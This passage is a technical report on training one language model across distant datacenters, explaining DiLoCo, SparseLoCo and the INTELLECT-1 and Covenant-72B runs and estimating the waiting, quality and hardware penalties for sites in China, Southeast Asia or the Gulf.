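# Training one AI model across datacenters in different countries: measured penalties and an estimate for China, Southeast Asia and the Gulf

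## Why distance slows training, and how the loss is counted

Developers normally train a large language model in one datacenter, where thousands of chips exchange data so often that even modest distances between them would slow training. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that let groups of chips exchange data only occasionally, and several teams have used them to spread a single training run across cities and continents. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a model with 10 billion parameters trained on machines on three continents. Such runs achieve less than the same chips would in one place. The size of that loss determines how much a developer with some chips in China and some rented capacity in Southeast Asia or the Gulf could gain by combining them in one run.

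Here, a *site* is a group of chips on one fast local network, usually a single datacenter. Slower long-distance links connect the sites.

### One training step

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large training runs from the company Hugging Face, divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and predicts what follows each position. In the backward pass, the software compares those predictions with the real text and computes the gradient, which has one number for each weight. That number gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if the weight moved a little. In the optimizer step, the software uses the gradient to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.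 Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through this cycle about 235,000 times.

To speed this up, developers use data-parallel training. They make several full copies of the model and give each copy a different share of the batch, so each computes a different gradient. If each copy applied only its own gradient, the copies would become different models. Instead, they average their gradients before every optimizer step and all apply the same update. The result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

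A gradient is as large as the model, so at 16 bits per weight, training a 10-billion-parameter model means sending 160 gigabits at every step. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing part of a step for such a model at 0.8 seconds. Networks inside a datacenter can keep up with that. The software also hides much of the transfer time by sending the gradients of the model's last layers while the chips are still computing those of the earlier ones. A link between cities usually can't keep up, for two reasons.

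### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Latency is how long a signal takes to get from one end to the other. A film of 5 gigabytes, or 40 gigabits, takes 400 seconds to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Ten times the bandwidth cuts that to 40 seconds. The distance to the server makes almost no difference, because light in glass fibre covers even 10,000 km in about a twentieth of a second. Distance matters much more if the computer fetches 1,000 tiny files and requests each one only after the last has arrived. With a server 10,000 km away, each round trip takes about a tenth of a second, so the job takes about 100 seconds, and more bandwidth would not shorten it.

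Training that syncs at every step can run into both problems. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, simulated data-parallel training of a 175-billion-parameter model on 8,192 chips in two datacenters, with a separate exchange for each layer of the model. Below 10 km the chips hid nearly all of the communication behind their computing. At 1,000 km over standard fibre, training on Nvidia's H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. On the older and slower A100 the multiple was about 4, since slower chips leave more time for signals to arrive. In a smaller version of the set-up, with 256 chips, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap of computing and communication by at most 0.66%. That is the case of the thousand tiny files. (The simulation's makers work for Corning, which sells optical fibre,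 and they were comparing standard fibre with a faster kind.)

The 26-fold slowdown comes from sending many small messages, each delayed by the latency, and is not inevitable over long distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a hypothetical run over 23 American sites on 4,800 km of fibre, with one large exchange per step. The signal crosses the network in 24 milliseconds and the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, compared with about 5 seconds of computing per step. Even if the chips waited for the whole exchange, training would take less than 5% longer. The same article reports that Nvidia has tested a similar strategy on a 340-billion-parameter model, between two datacenters 1,000 km apart.

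Epoch AI's scheme needs 6 petabits per second of bandwidth between neighbouring sites, which is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic submarine cable. That figure is for a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, and a smaller one would need less. But a developer who rents ordinary international capacity has far too little bandwidth, and the practical remedy is to sync less often.

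### DiLoCo

The method that most of the later runs build on is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. They adapted it from federated averaging, a technique that Google researchers had developed in 2017 to train models on many phones without collecting the phones' data. One round goes like this:

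1. Every site starts from the same weights and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each copy trains alone for H steps. It uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, which sets the size of each weight's move from running averages of that weight's recent gradients. Nothing crosses the long-distance links.
3. Each site subtracts its copy's new weights from the weights it started with. This difference is the *outer update*, and it condenses H steps of training into one set of numbers the size of the model.
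4. The sites exchange their outer updates and average them.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the starting weights, using Nesterov momentum. It keeps a running total of earlier averages, in which older ones fade, and moves the weights along that total as well as along the newest average. Directions on which successive rounds agree therefore gather speed.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the result, and the next round begins.

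The average in the fourth step is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right)$$

Here M is the number of copies, θ_old the shared weights at the start of the round, θ_m the weights of copy m after its H steps alone, and Δ the averaged outer update. Each difference is the old weights minus the new, so that Δ behaves like a gradient, which an optimizer subtracts. With a plain second optimizer and a learning rate of 1, the new shared weights would be the mean of the copies. Douillard and colleagues found that Nesterov momentum worked better, with a learning rate of 0.7 and a momentum of 0.9.

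The exchange that combines the copies is a *sync*, and H is the *sync interval*. A DiLoCo sync carries as much data as a data-parallel one, so the saving comes entirely from syncing less often. At H = 500, the setting Douillard and colleagues preferred, the links carry one five-hundredth of the traffic. Each copy keeps its own AdamW running averages. Sending them too would triple the data, and doing so brought no significant improvement.

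In the main 2023 DiLoCo experiment, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model trained for 64,000 steps, syncing 128 times, after 24,000 steps of ordinary training. The final model reached a perplexity of 15.02. (Perplexity measures prediction error on text outside the training set, and lower is better.) Data-parallel training with the same compute and data reached 15.30, slightly worse than DiLoCo. But that baseline used a batch eight times the normal size, which is not the most efficient way to use compute. A single copy that kept the normal batch size and took eight times as many steps, again with the same compute, reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Whether DiLoCo lost anything therefore depends on the baseline, and Douillard and colleagues listed lower compute and data efficiency among the method's limitations.

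### Three penalties

A split run can fall short of a single-site run in three ways, and the measurements only make sense if one keeps them apart. The *waiting penalty* is compute lost because chips wait for transfers between sites. The *quality penalty* is the extra compute that a split run needs to reach the evaluation loss of a single-site run, where evaluation loss is the model's prediction error on text held out of training (perplexity is the same quantity on another scale). The *hardware penalty* is compute lost because sites differ in speed or chip type, or because equipment fails. Put together:

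**effective compute = raw compute × compute utilization × quality factor × hardware factor**

Raw compute is what the same chips would deliver in the same time at one site. Each factor normally lies between 0 and 1. If the factors are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.68, so two equal sites do the work of about 1.4 sites. The developer loses about a third of the raw compute but still gets more done than with one site alone. If the product falls to 0.5, two equal sites do no more work than one.

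**Waiting.** Compute utilization is the share of time in which chips compute instead of waiting for data from other sites. In a *blocking* sync, the chips stop until the transfer is complete, and so

compute utilization = computing time / (computing time + sync time)

where computing time is H times the length of a step. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give a simple case. A step takes 4 seconds and a sync over the public internet takes 60. If the copies sync after every step, utilization is 4/64, or 6.25%. If they sync every 500 steps, it is 2,000/2,060, or 97%.

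The sync time is roughly the number of bits each site must send divided by the bandwidth, plus a few round trips of latency. Sites usually average their updates by passing pieces of them around a ring. Each site then sends the model's size times 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses the same factor, which is 1 for two sites, 1.75 for eight, and always below 2.

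When a model of 405 billion parameters is trained across two sites at 16 bits per weight, each sync moves 6,480 gigabits each way, which takes 3,240 seconds over a link of 2 gigabits per second. Charles and colleagues put the step time of such a model at 26 seconds, so 100 steps between syncs take 2,600 seconds, and utilization is 45%. Their more detailed simulation gives 50% for the same link and interval, so the short formula is close enough for estimates. In the simulation, data-parallel training needs about 127 gigabits per second to reach 50%.

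Latency adds very little to the sync time. If the two sites are 6,000 km apart, a round trip takes 0.06 seconds, so ten round trips add 0.6 seconds to a 54-minute sync. When syncs are rare, the length of the route matters much less than the capacity a developer can get on it.

In an *overlapped* sync, the chips keep training during the transfer and wait only if it outlasts the computing they can do in the meantime. In the example, a link of 2.5 gigabits per second would hold a run with blocking syncs to 50% utilization, while full overlap would bring it to nearly 100%. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, noted that only overlap can reach full utilization, and they combined it with sending the model in pieces. However, each update arrives late, after the copies have trained further. Overlap can therefore turn some of the waiting penalty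 into a quality penalty, so a run that reports 100% utilization may still have lost quality.

**Quality.** This penalty is the hardest to see because the chips stay busy the whole time. Detecting it requires training a comparable model the ordinary way and comparing evaluation losses. The gap is often only around 1%, but closing it can take much more than 1% extra compute. Charles and colleagues found that the loss of data-parallel models follows L ≈ 18.1 × N^(−0.0953), where L is the evaluation loss and N is the number of parameters. They trained every model on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, and loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.048. On that curve, removing a 1% excess in loss takes about 23% more compute, which is a quality factor of 0.81. This conversion is rough because the fit covers only models of up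 to 2.4 billion parameters and lets loss fall toward zero, although some of any text is unpredictable. If loss has a floor above zero, removing a 1% excess takes more compute as a model gets close to it.

In the 2023 paper, raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%, which Douillard and colleagues called very mild. This corresponds to about 1% higher loss. If the exchange rate between loss and compute carried over to their small model, offsetting that increase would have taken about a quarter more compute. Epoch AI uses the same kind of conversion when it equates moving from one node to eight with cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5.

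**Hardware.** In the original DiLoCo, every copy must finish its H steps before the sync can begin, so the fastest site waits for the slowest. If one site needs 10 seconds per step and another needs 12, the faster one is idle for a sixth of the time, and the pair delivers 91% of its combined capacity. Giving the faster site a larger share of each batch recovers most of the lost capacity. Newer asynchronous variants let sites proceed without waiting for each other, and Google DeepMind (2026) has used one to mix two generations of its own chips in a single run. Breakdowns can also cause waiting. Some published utilization figures combine time spent waiting for data with time spent waiting for a slow or broken site, and deducting separately for hardware from those figures would count some of the loss twice.

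### A figure that already includes the waiting

Many developers report *model FLOPS utilization* (MFU), the useful arithmetic a run performed as a share of its chips' theoretical maximum. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens processed per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the chips' peak operations per second. Chips process no tokens while they wait, so MFU measured over a whole run already includes the waiting penalty, and multiplying it by compute utilization counts that penalty twice.

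Compute utilization and MFU moved together in INTELLECT-1. Jaghouar and colleagues reported compute utilization of 83 to 96% and MFU of 36.2 to 41.4%, and the low end of each range is about 87% of the high end. Multiplying 36.2% by 83% to get 30% would count the waiting time twice, because MFU already reflects it. Dividing the split run's MFU by the MFU that the same chips reach on the same model at one site shows the waiting penalty. An MFU near 40% does not by itself indicate a distance penalty, since single-site runs also fall far short of the theoretical maximum; Epoch AI assumed 30% for its hypothetical run. MFU also excludes the quality penalty, because each token counts the same however little the model learned from it.

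### A few large sites or thousands of small ones

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of long-distance training that policy debates often conflate. In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates a run over several distant pools of compute. They name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained across more than one datacenter, at distances that neither company has published. In *decentralised* training, a community contributes the machines and no central body coordinates them. No run has been fully decentralised, but their example is INTELLECT-1, which had 30 independent contributors. Other authors use the terms differently. Both Epoch AI articles use "decentralized", although the one about 23 sites concerns a single company's datacenters.

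A run split between China and a rented datacenter abroad would be distributed in this sense, which changes the expected penalty. It would have perhaps two to four copies instead of dozens or thousands, and the quality penalty grows with the number of copies. A single operator could lease fixed capacity between the sites rather than rely on home connections, whose typical upload speed Epoch AI puts at 60 megabits per second. The operator would also not need to guard against strangers who send false updates. Community runs are still useful evidence because their organisers have published waiting times and utilization in more detail than most large companies, but the links and machines they measured were mostly worse than those a large developer would rent.

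## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: training over the public internet

In July 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect tested DiLoCo on rented machines connected only by the public internet. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) describes the training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four machines in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. Each machine had eight H100 chips and held one copy of the model, and the links carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. The copies trained separately for 500 steps, or about 67.5 minutes, and then spent 300 seconds synchronizing, so transfers took 6.9% of the time. The fastest machine also had to wait for the others. Overall utilization was 90 to 95%.

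DiLoCo did less well on model quality. In a separate test of the same model, Jaghouar and colleagues compared it with data-parallel training on two neighbouring machines, using the same amount of compute. Data-parallel training reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the copies synced every 125 steps and 11.14 when they synced every 500. At the rough exchange rate between loss and compute from the previous section, DiLoCo would need about 22% and 66% more compute to close those gaps. Comparing the training curves directly gives about 20% for the shorter interval. The test across two continents used the longer interval, so its high utilization came with the larger quality penalty. Syncing every 125 steps over the same links would have lowered utilization to about 77%. After both penalties, the four machines did the work of roughly 2.3 machines at one site, and the shorter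 interval would have raised that only to 2.5. In the abstract of a workshop version of *OpenDiLoCo*, the team warned that DiLoCo does not necessarily replace data-parallel training, because it uses compute less efficiently in short runs.

### INTELLECT-1

Three months later Prime Intellect began a much larger run, INTELLECT-1. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model of 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days, from 10 October to 22 November 2024. Researchers usually estimate a run's compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives 6 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) for this run. It started on four nodes and grew to as many as 14. Each node was one server with eight H100s and held one copy of the model, so at most 112 chips were training at once. The nodes were in up to eight datacenters in North America, Europe and Asia. The links between datacenters had maximum speeds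 of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, roughly a thousandth of what a fast datacenter network provides.

To cope with such links, the copies synced only every 100 steps and sent their outer updates in 8-bit form. An outer update normally contains a 32-bit number for each weight. The software divides the range within six standard deviations of the average into 256 equal buckets. It then sends an 8-bit bucket number for each weight, along with a short table of the average value in each bucket. The receiving node looks up the values, adds them at full precision and rounds again only when it passes the sum on, because adding the bucket numbers directly would lose accuracy. Jaghouar and colleagues argued that rounding harms outer updates less than it harms weights, because an outer update records only a change.

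Compared with data-parallel training that uses 32-bit gradients, sending a quarter as many bits per sync and syncing a hundredth as often cuts traffic by a factor of 400. The reduction is a factor of 200 compared with 16-bit gradients.

The next table shows what they measured, along with two added columns marked "calculated". These give utilization, according to the formula in the previous section, and the bandwidth that each sync time implies.

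| Location of nodes | Computing between syncs | Median sync | Utilization, reported | Utilization, calculated | MFU | Effective bandwidth, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No syncs | 38 min | – | 100% | 100% | 43.3% | – |
| US | 38 min | 103 s | 95.7% | 95.7% | 41.4% | 1.2–1.4 Gbit/s |
| US and Europe | 38 min | 382 s | 85.6% | 85.6% | 37.1% | 0.31–0.39 Gbit/s |
| US, Europe and Asia | 38 min | 469 s | 83.0% | 82.9% | 36.0% | 0.26–0.32 Gbit/s |

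The calculated utilization matches the reported figures. MFU fell in the same proportion, from 43.3% to 36.0% (83% of the original), so waiting for syncs explains all the lost throughput in these measurements.

The bandwidth figures are calculated from the size of the exchange. At 8 bits per weight, an outer update for 10 billion weights is 80 gigabits. Each node sends 1.86 times as much, or 149 gigabits, in a ring of 14 nodes, and 120 gigabits in a ring of four. The figures are ranges because Jaghouar and colleagues do not give the number of nodes for each row. Nodes within the US exchanged data at more than 1 gigabit per second. The global ring reached only about 0.3 gigabits per second, which is below the range they quote for their links.

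A ring runs only as fast as its slowest connection, so one poor link across an ocean delays every node. Even if each of the ring's 26 stages had a tenth of a second of latency, that would account for less than 3 of the global sync's 469 seconds. At 4 gigabits per second, the maximum the team designed its software for, the same sync would have taken 37 seconds and utilization would have been 98%.

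Elsewhere in the same paper, Jaghouar and colleagues put communication at only 2 to 10% of total training time. However, their median sync times imply 4% within the US, 14% with Europe included and 17% for the global ring. In the same passage as the 2 to 10% estimate, they mention average syncs of 2 minutes in the US and 10 minutes globally, which would be 5% and 21%. For an intercontinental run on ordinary internet links, 17% is the better figure.

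### Slow links, lost nodes and missing days

Some global syncs took twice as long as the median, which lowered utilization for those rounds to 71%. Fast links also slowed down for no apparent reason. To deal with this, the team ran a background program that kept measuring the speed of every link and rearranged the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible.

Part of the trouble came from the software. The library that handled the exchanges required all the machines to be on one private network, so the team connected them through a commercial virtual private network (VPN), which was a bottleneck, especially between continents. A developer with leased capacity and purpose-built software would avoid much of this, so the 17% probably overstates the effect of distance alone.

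Nodes also dropped out. The software removed any node that sent no signal for six seconds, and the others kept training. That worked when one node left, but when 4 of 12 disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved checkpoint. In a run split equally between two sites, an outage at one would remove half the chips.

New nodes also delayed training. Each had to download the current state of the model, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The team tried to keep training during the download, but saw small jumps in the new nodes' loss and decided to pause all the nodes instead. These pauses happened only every few days.

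Interruptions seem to have taken up more time than the utilization figures suggest. Step 74,700 came about 80% of the way through, so the whole run had roughly 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds of 100 steps. At 38 minutes a round, the computing takes just under 25 days, and a global sync after every round adds another five, for a total of 30. The run lasted 42 days. Jaghouar and colleagues do not break down the remaining 12, which would include pauses for new nodes, the return to a checkpoint and any other downtime. The run therefore spent less than 60% of its calendar time computing. Most of the unexplained time was probably due to new software and donated machines, so it belongs under the hardware penalty.

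### Why the quality penalty of INTELLECT-1 is unknown

Measuring the quality penalty would have required training the same model on the same data at a single site, roughly doubling the compute bill. The team instead compared INTELLECT-1 with published models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it scored 37.5%, between LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%), two Meta models from 2023 that were also trained on 1 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it scored 72.3%, below both LLaMA-7B (78.2%) and LLaMA-13B (81.1%). DiLoCo, the choice of training text or the learning rate may have caused the shortfall, since the Meta models differed from INTELLECT-1 in all three.

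Epoch AI indirectly compared INTELLECT-1 with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. From published benchmark results, Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B scores about the same, so Epoch AI concluded that the loss of performance looks modest.

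That comparison is an easy test for INTELLECT-1. Spending 6 × 10²² FLOP on 1.5 billion parameters means training on nearly 7 trillion tokens, or more than 4,000 per parameter. Developers train small models for that long because they are cheap to run, even though a larger model would learn more from the same compute. INTELLECT-1 used a much more efficient ratio, 100 tokens per parameter, but only matched the smaller model. Weaker training data could explain this as easily as DiLoCo could, so the comparison is consistent with a quality penalty from DiLoCo anywhere from negligible to large.

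### SparseLoCo: sending one weight in 64

Larger models have larger outer updates. With 8-bit updates sent over INTELLECT-1's global links, each sync of a 72-billion-parameter model would have taken about 57 minutes. The company Covenant AI and its academic partners therefore developed SparseLoCo, a method that sends only a small part of each update (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*).

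After its H steps alone, each copy adds its outer update to a store of leftovers from earlier rounds and picks out the largest entries in that store. It rounds those entries to 2 bits, sends them, and keeps the rest for later. In symbols, for copy m:

$$e_m \leftarrow \beta e_m + (\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m), \qquad s_m = Q(\text{Top-}k(e_m)), \qquad e_m \leftarrow e_m - s_m$$

Here e_m is the store, and β, set to 0.95, gradually shrinks old leftovers. Top-k keeps the k largest entries in each block of 4,096 weights and sets the others to zero. Q rounds each kept entry to one of four values, and s_m is the message the copy sends. The shared weights then move by the average of all the messages.

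A small change that recurs round after round builds up in the store until it is large enough to send. The store therefore also replaces DiLoCo's Nesterov momentum. When Sarfi and colleagues kept the momentum and added the selection step, the results became much worse at high compression. Rounding to as few as 2 bits did no harm, but rounding to 1 bit raised their test model's loss from 2.70 to 4.79.

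Unlike INTELLECT-1, SparseLoCo has been through controlled tests. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model of 512 million parameters on the same data with each method and recorded the final evaluation loss:

| Method | Share of weights sent | 8 copies | 16 copies | 32 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 100% | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
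| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 1.56% | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.79 |
| DiLoCo, H = 50 | 100% | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 50 | 6.25% | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 50 | 1.56% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo while sending far less data when it sent the right share of weights. The best share rises with the sync interval, presumably because more weights change meaningfully between syncs. Sending 1.56% of weights worked well enough at H = 15 but did worse than DiLoCo at H = 50.

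Covenant-72B sent 1.56% of weights at H = 30 with up to 20 copies. The nearest results in the table are the losses for 16 copies, 2.76 and 2.92, which are 2.6% and 8.6% above ordinary training. At the rough exchange rate, even the smaller excess is equivalent to about 70% more compute. The penalty was smaller in a test with 2 billion parameters, where 16 copies sending 6.25% of weights at H = 50 reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training. That gap is equivalent to about 20% more compute, although rounding to two decimals means it could be anywhere from 9 to 31%. Sarfi and colleagues judged an exact comparison at 72 billion parameters impractically expensive.

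### Covenant-72B

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. That took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Anyone could join without approval, and a blockchain kept track of participants and their rewards. Each participant held one copy of the model, normally on eight Nvidia B200 chips. Software tested whether a participant's update lowered the loss on sample text. Each round used at most 20 of the updates that passed, and 16.9 on average. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

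Each round of Covenant-72B's training had a 20-minute window for 30 training steps, followed by a sync that took 70 seconds on average. Utilization was therefore 1,200/1,270 seconds, or 94.5%, for a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

Compression accounts for most of the improvement. For each block of 4,096 weights, a copy sent 64 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. The whole update was about 16 gigabits.

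The published bandwidth does not fit these figures. Lidin and colleagues report limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Uploading 16 gigabits at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, twice as long as the whole 70-second sync. Each participant also downloads the updates of the 19 others, about 302 gigabits. At 500 megabits per second this takes ten minutes, which would have reduced utilization to about two-thirds. Finishing in 70 seconds requires a download speed of about 4.3 gigabits per second. The numbers would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes rather than megabits per second, which would make them eight times larger. Either way, the run is poor evidence that 20 copies of a 72-billion-parameter model can train efficiently on 500-megabit connections.

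In Covenant-72B, every participant downloaded every other participant's update, so traffic grew with the number of copies. With only two copies, one at each site, each site would download a single 16-gigabit update, which takes 32 seconds even at 500 megabits per second.

The 94.5% also counts the whole 20-minute window as computing time, but all participants had the same window, so a machine that finished its 30 steps early sat idle for the rest of it. The batch size allows a rough estimate of chip utilization. Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 9,800 tokens per second. For a model of this size, that requires 4.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second across eight chips, about 24% of the B200's peak at 16-bit precision. INTELLECT-1 achieved 36 to 41% on its H100s. Covenant-72B spent less time waiting for the network, but it seems to have used its chips less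 efficiently for reasons unrelated to distance.

The finished model compares well with older models of its size. Lidin and colleagues tested all the models below in the same way, so the INTELLECT-1 scores differ from those above. K2 is an open model trained in a conventional datacenter. The compute column is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²³ FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
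|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | 0.6 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Covenant-72B | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2 | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70B | 2T | 8.4 | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scored higher than both datacenter models, K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, on MMLU but lower on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. It trailed both on MMLU too until roughly the last 1% of training, when the team switched to a selected mix of text that included instructions, code and mathematics. The switch raised its MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%.

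The comparison also favors Covenant-72B because LLaMA-2 is older. LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, as Clark (2026) points out in *ImportAI 449*, while Covenant-72B learned mostly from DCLM, a web dataset published in 2024. Better data could easily hide a quality penalty of the size that the small controlled tests suggest. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes. Late in Covenant-72B's training, the loss also stopped improving, and the team reduced the size of the outer steps by about a third to get it falling again.

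Models trained over the internet can also perform very poorly. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained on 1.2 trillion tokens with a different compression method. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%.

### The gap to frontier compute

Covenant-72B's training run used about 160 chips at a time. Clark compares this with the tens to hundreds of thousands that developers use for frontier models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B and 8,000 times as much as INTELLECT-1.

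Some leading models need less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a statement by Anthropic that most of its 2026 Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many used considerably less. That upper limit is about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B. A reply to the post adds that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

The largest datacenter in 2025 could complete an estimated 800 or more Covenant-72B runs a month, which is more than one an hour. This figure assumes that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it is based on Lee (2025), who estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the site could complete more than 20 GPT-4-size training runs a month. Lee expected that number to more than double by the end of 2026. INTELLECT-1 is also far less capable than Claude Fable 5.2, with an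 estimated score of 98 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the 174 that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report for Fable in *The Epoch Brief*.

In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and that of frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Covenant-72B appeared about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times the compute. That is growth of just under 5-fold a year, which is below the 20-fold trend and no faster than the frontier.

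Epoch AI may also have overestimated the Covenant network's throughput. Its estimate was 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 1/300 of a frontier datacenter's throughput. Lidin and colleagues later published a batch size and step time that imply less than a tenth of that estimate with all 20 participants active, or about 1/3,500 of the datacenter's throughput.

The gap exists mainly because these projects had so few chips. A company with several thousand chips at each of two sites would pass Covenant-72B's total compute in weeks, even after large penalties, but it couldn't count on the same utilization. If each INTELLECT-1 node had had 80 chips instead of eight, with the same batch size, the 100 steps between syncs would have taken less than 4 minutes. The global sync would still have taken 469 seconds, so utilization would have fallen from 83% to 33%. To keep it at 83%, the operator would have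 needed ten times the bandwidth or an outer update a tenth of the size.

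## Google's tests with two, four and eight copies

Nobody knows how much quality INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B lost by being trained across several sites, because neither had a single-site version for comparison. The best controlled evidence is from Charles and colleagues at Google, who trained the same models with and without DiLoCo and compared the evaluation losses. They only simulated the slow links, so the differences in loss measure only the quality penalty.

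Google's researchers trained models of nine sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters, on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. At each size they compared data-parallel training with DiLoCo, which used one, two, four or eight copies of the model and synced every 30 steps. They didn't test eight copies at the two largest sizes. The copies split each batch evenly, so with four copies, each processed a quarter of it. All runs of a given size used the same number of tokens and therefore the same compute. For the seven sizes up to 2.4 billion parameters, the researchers searched for the best learning rate and batch size for each method. Without that search, a badly tuned baseline could have made DiLoCo look better than it is.

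The table gives the loss of data-parallel training and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss differed from it. A plus sign means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90M | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 335M | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
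| 1.3B | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4B | 2.224 | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.27% | – |
| 10B | 2.090 | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | – |

More copies meant a higher loss at almost every size, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Two copies slightly beat data-parallel training from 2.4 billion parameters upward. The four-copy gap shrank from 2.0% to 0.3% and then stopped shrinking: it was 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.29% at 10 billion. (For four copies at 4 billion parameters the paper prints +0.18%, but the losses it prints, 2.230 and 2.224, differ by 0.27%.)

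The results for the two largest models are less certain because Charles and colleagues did not tune their settings. They predicted the settings from trends in the smaller models, using two methods for DiLoCo but only one for data-parallel training. For DiLoCo with one copy at 10 billion parameters, switching methods changed the loss from 2.086 to 2.103, or 0.8%. That is four times the gap between DiLoCo with two copies and data-parallel training, so better settings for the data-parallel run could have eliminated DiLoCo's lead.

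With a single copy there is nothing to average, but DiLoCo's second optimizer still adds its momentum every 30 steps, and this alone lowered the loss at every size. The two-copy figures therefore combine the benefit of the second optimizer with the harm from splitting. A developer with one site could also use the second optimizer, so one-copy DiLoCo is a better baseline for measuring the effect of splitting. Compared with that baseline, two copies were 0.3% worse at 2.4 billion parameters and level at 10 billion, while four copies were 0.6% worse at 2.4 billion and 0.5% worse at 10 billion.

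### From loss to compute

As noted in the first section, removing a 1% excess in loss takes about 23% more compute, and the same method works for an excess of any size. On Charles and colleagues' data-parallel curve, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.0477. Since 1/0.0477 is about 21, a run whose loss is too high by a factor of r needs about r^21 times the compute to remove the excess.

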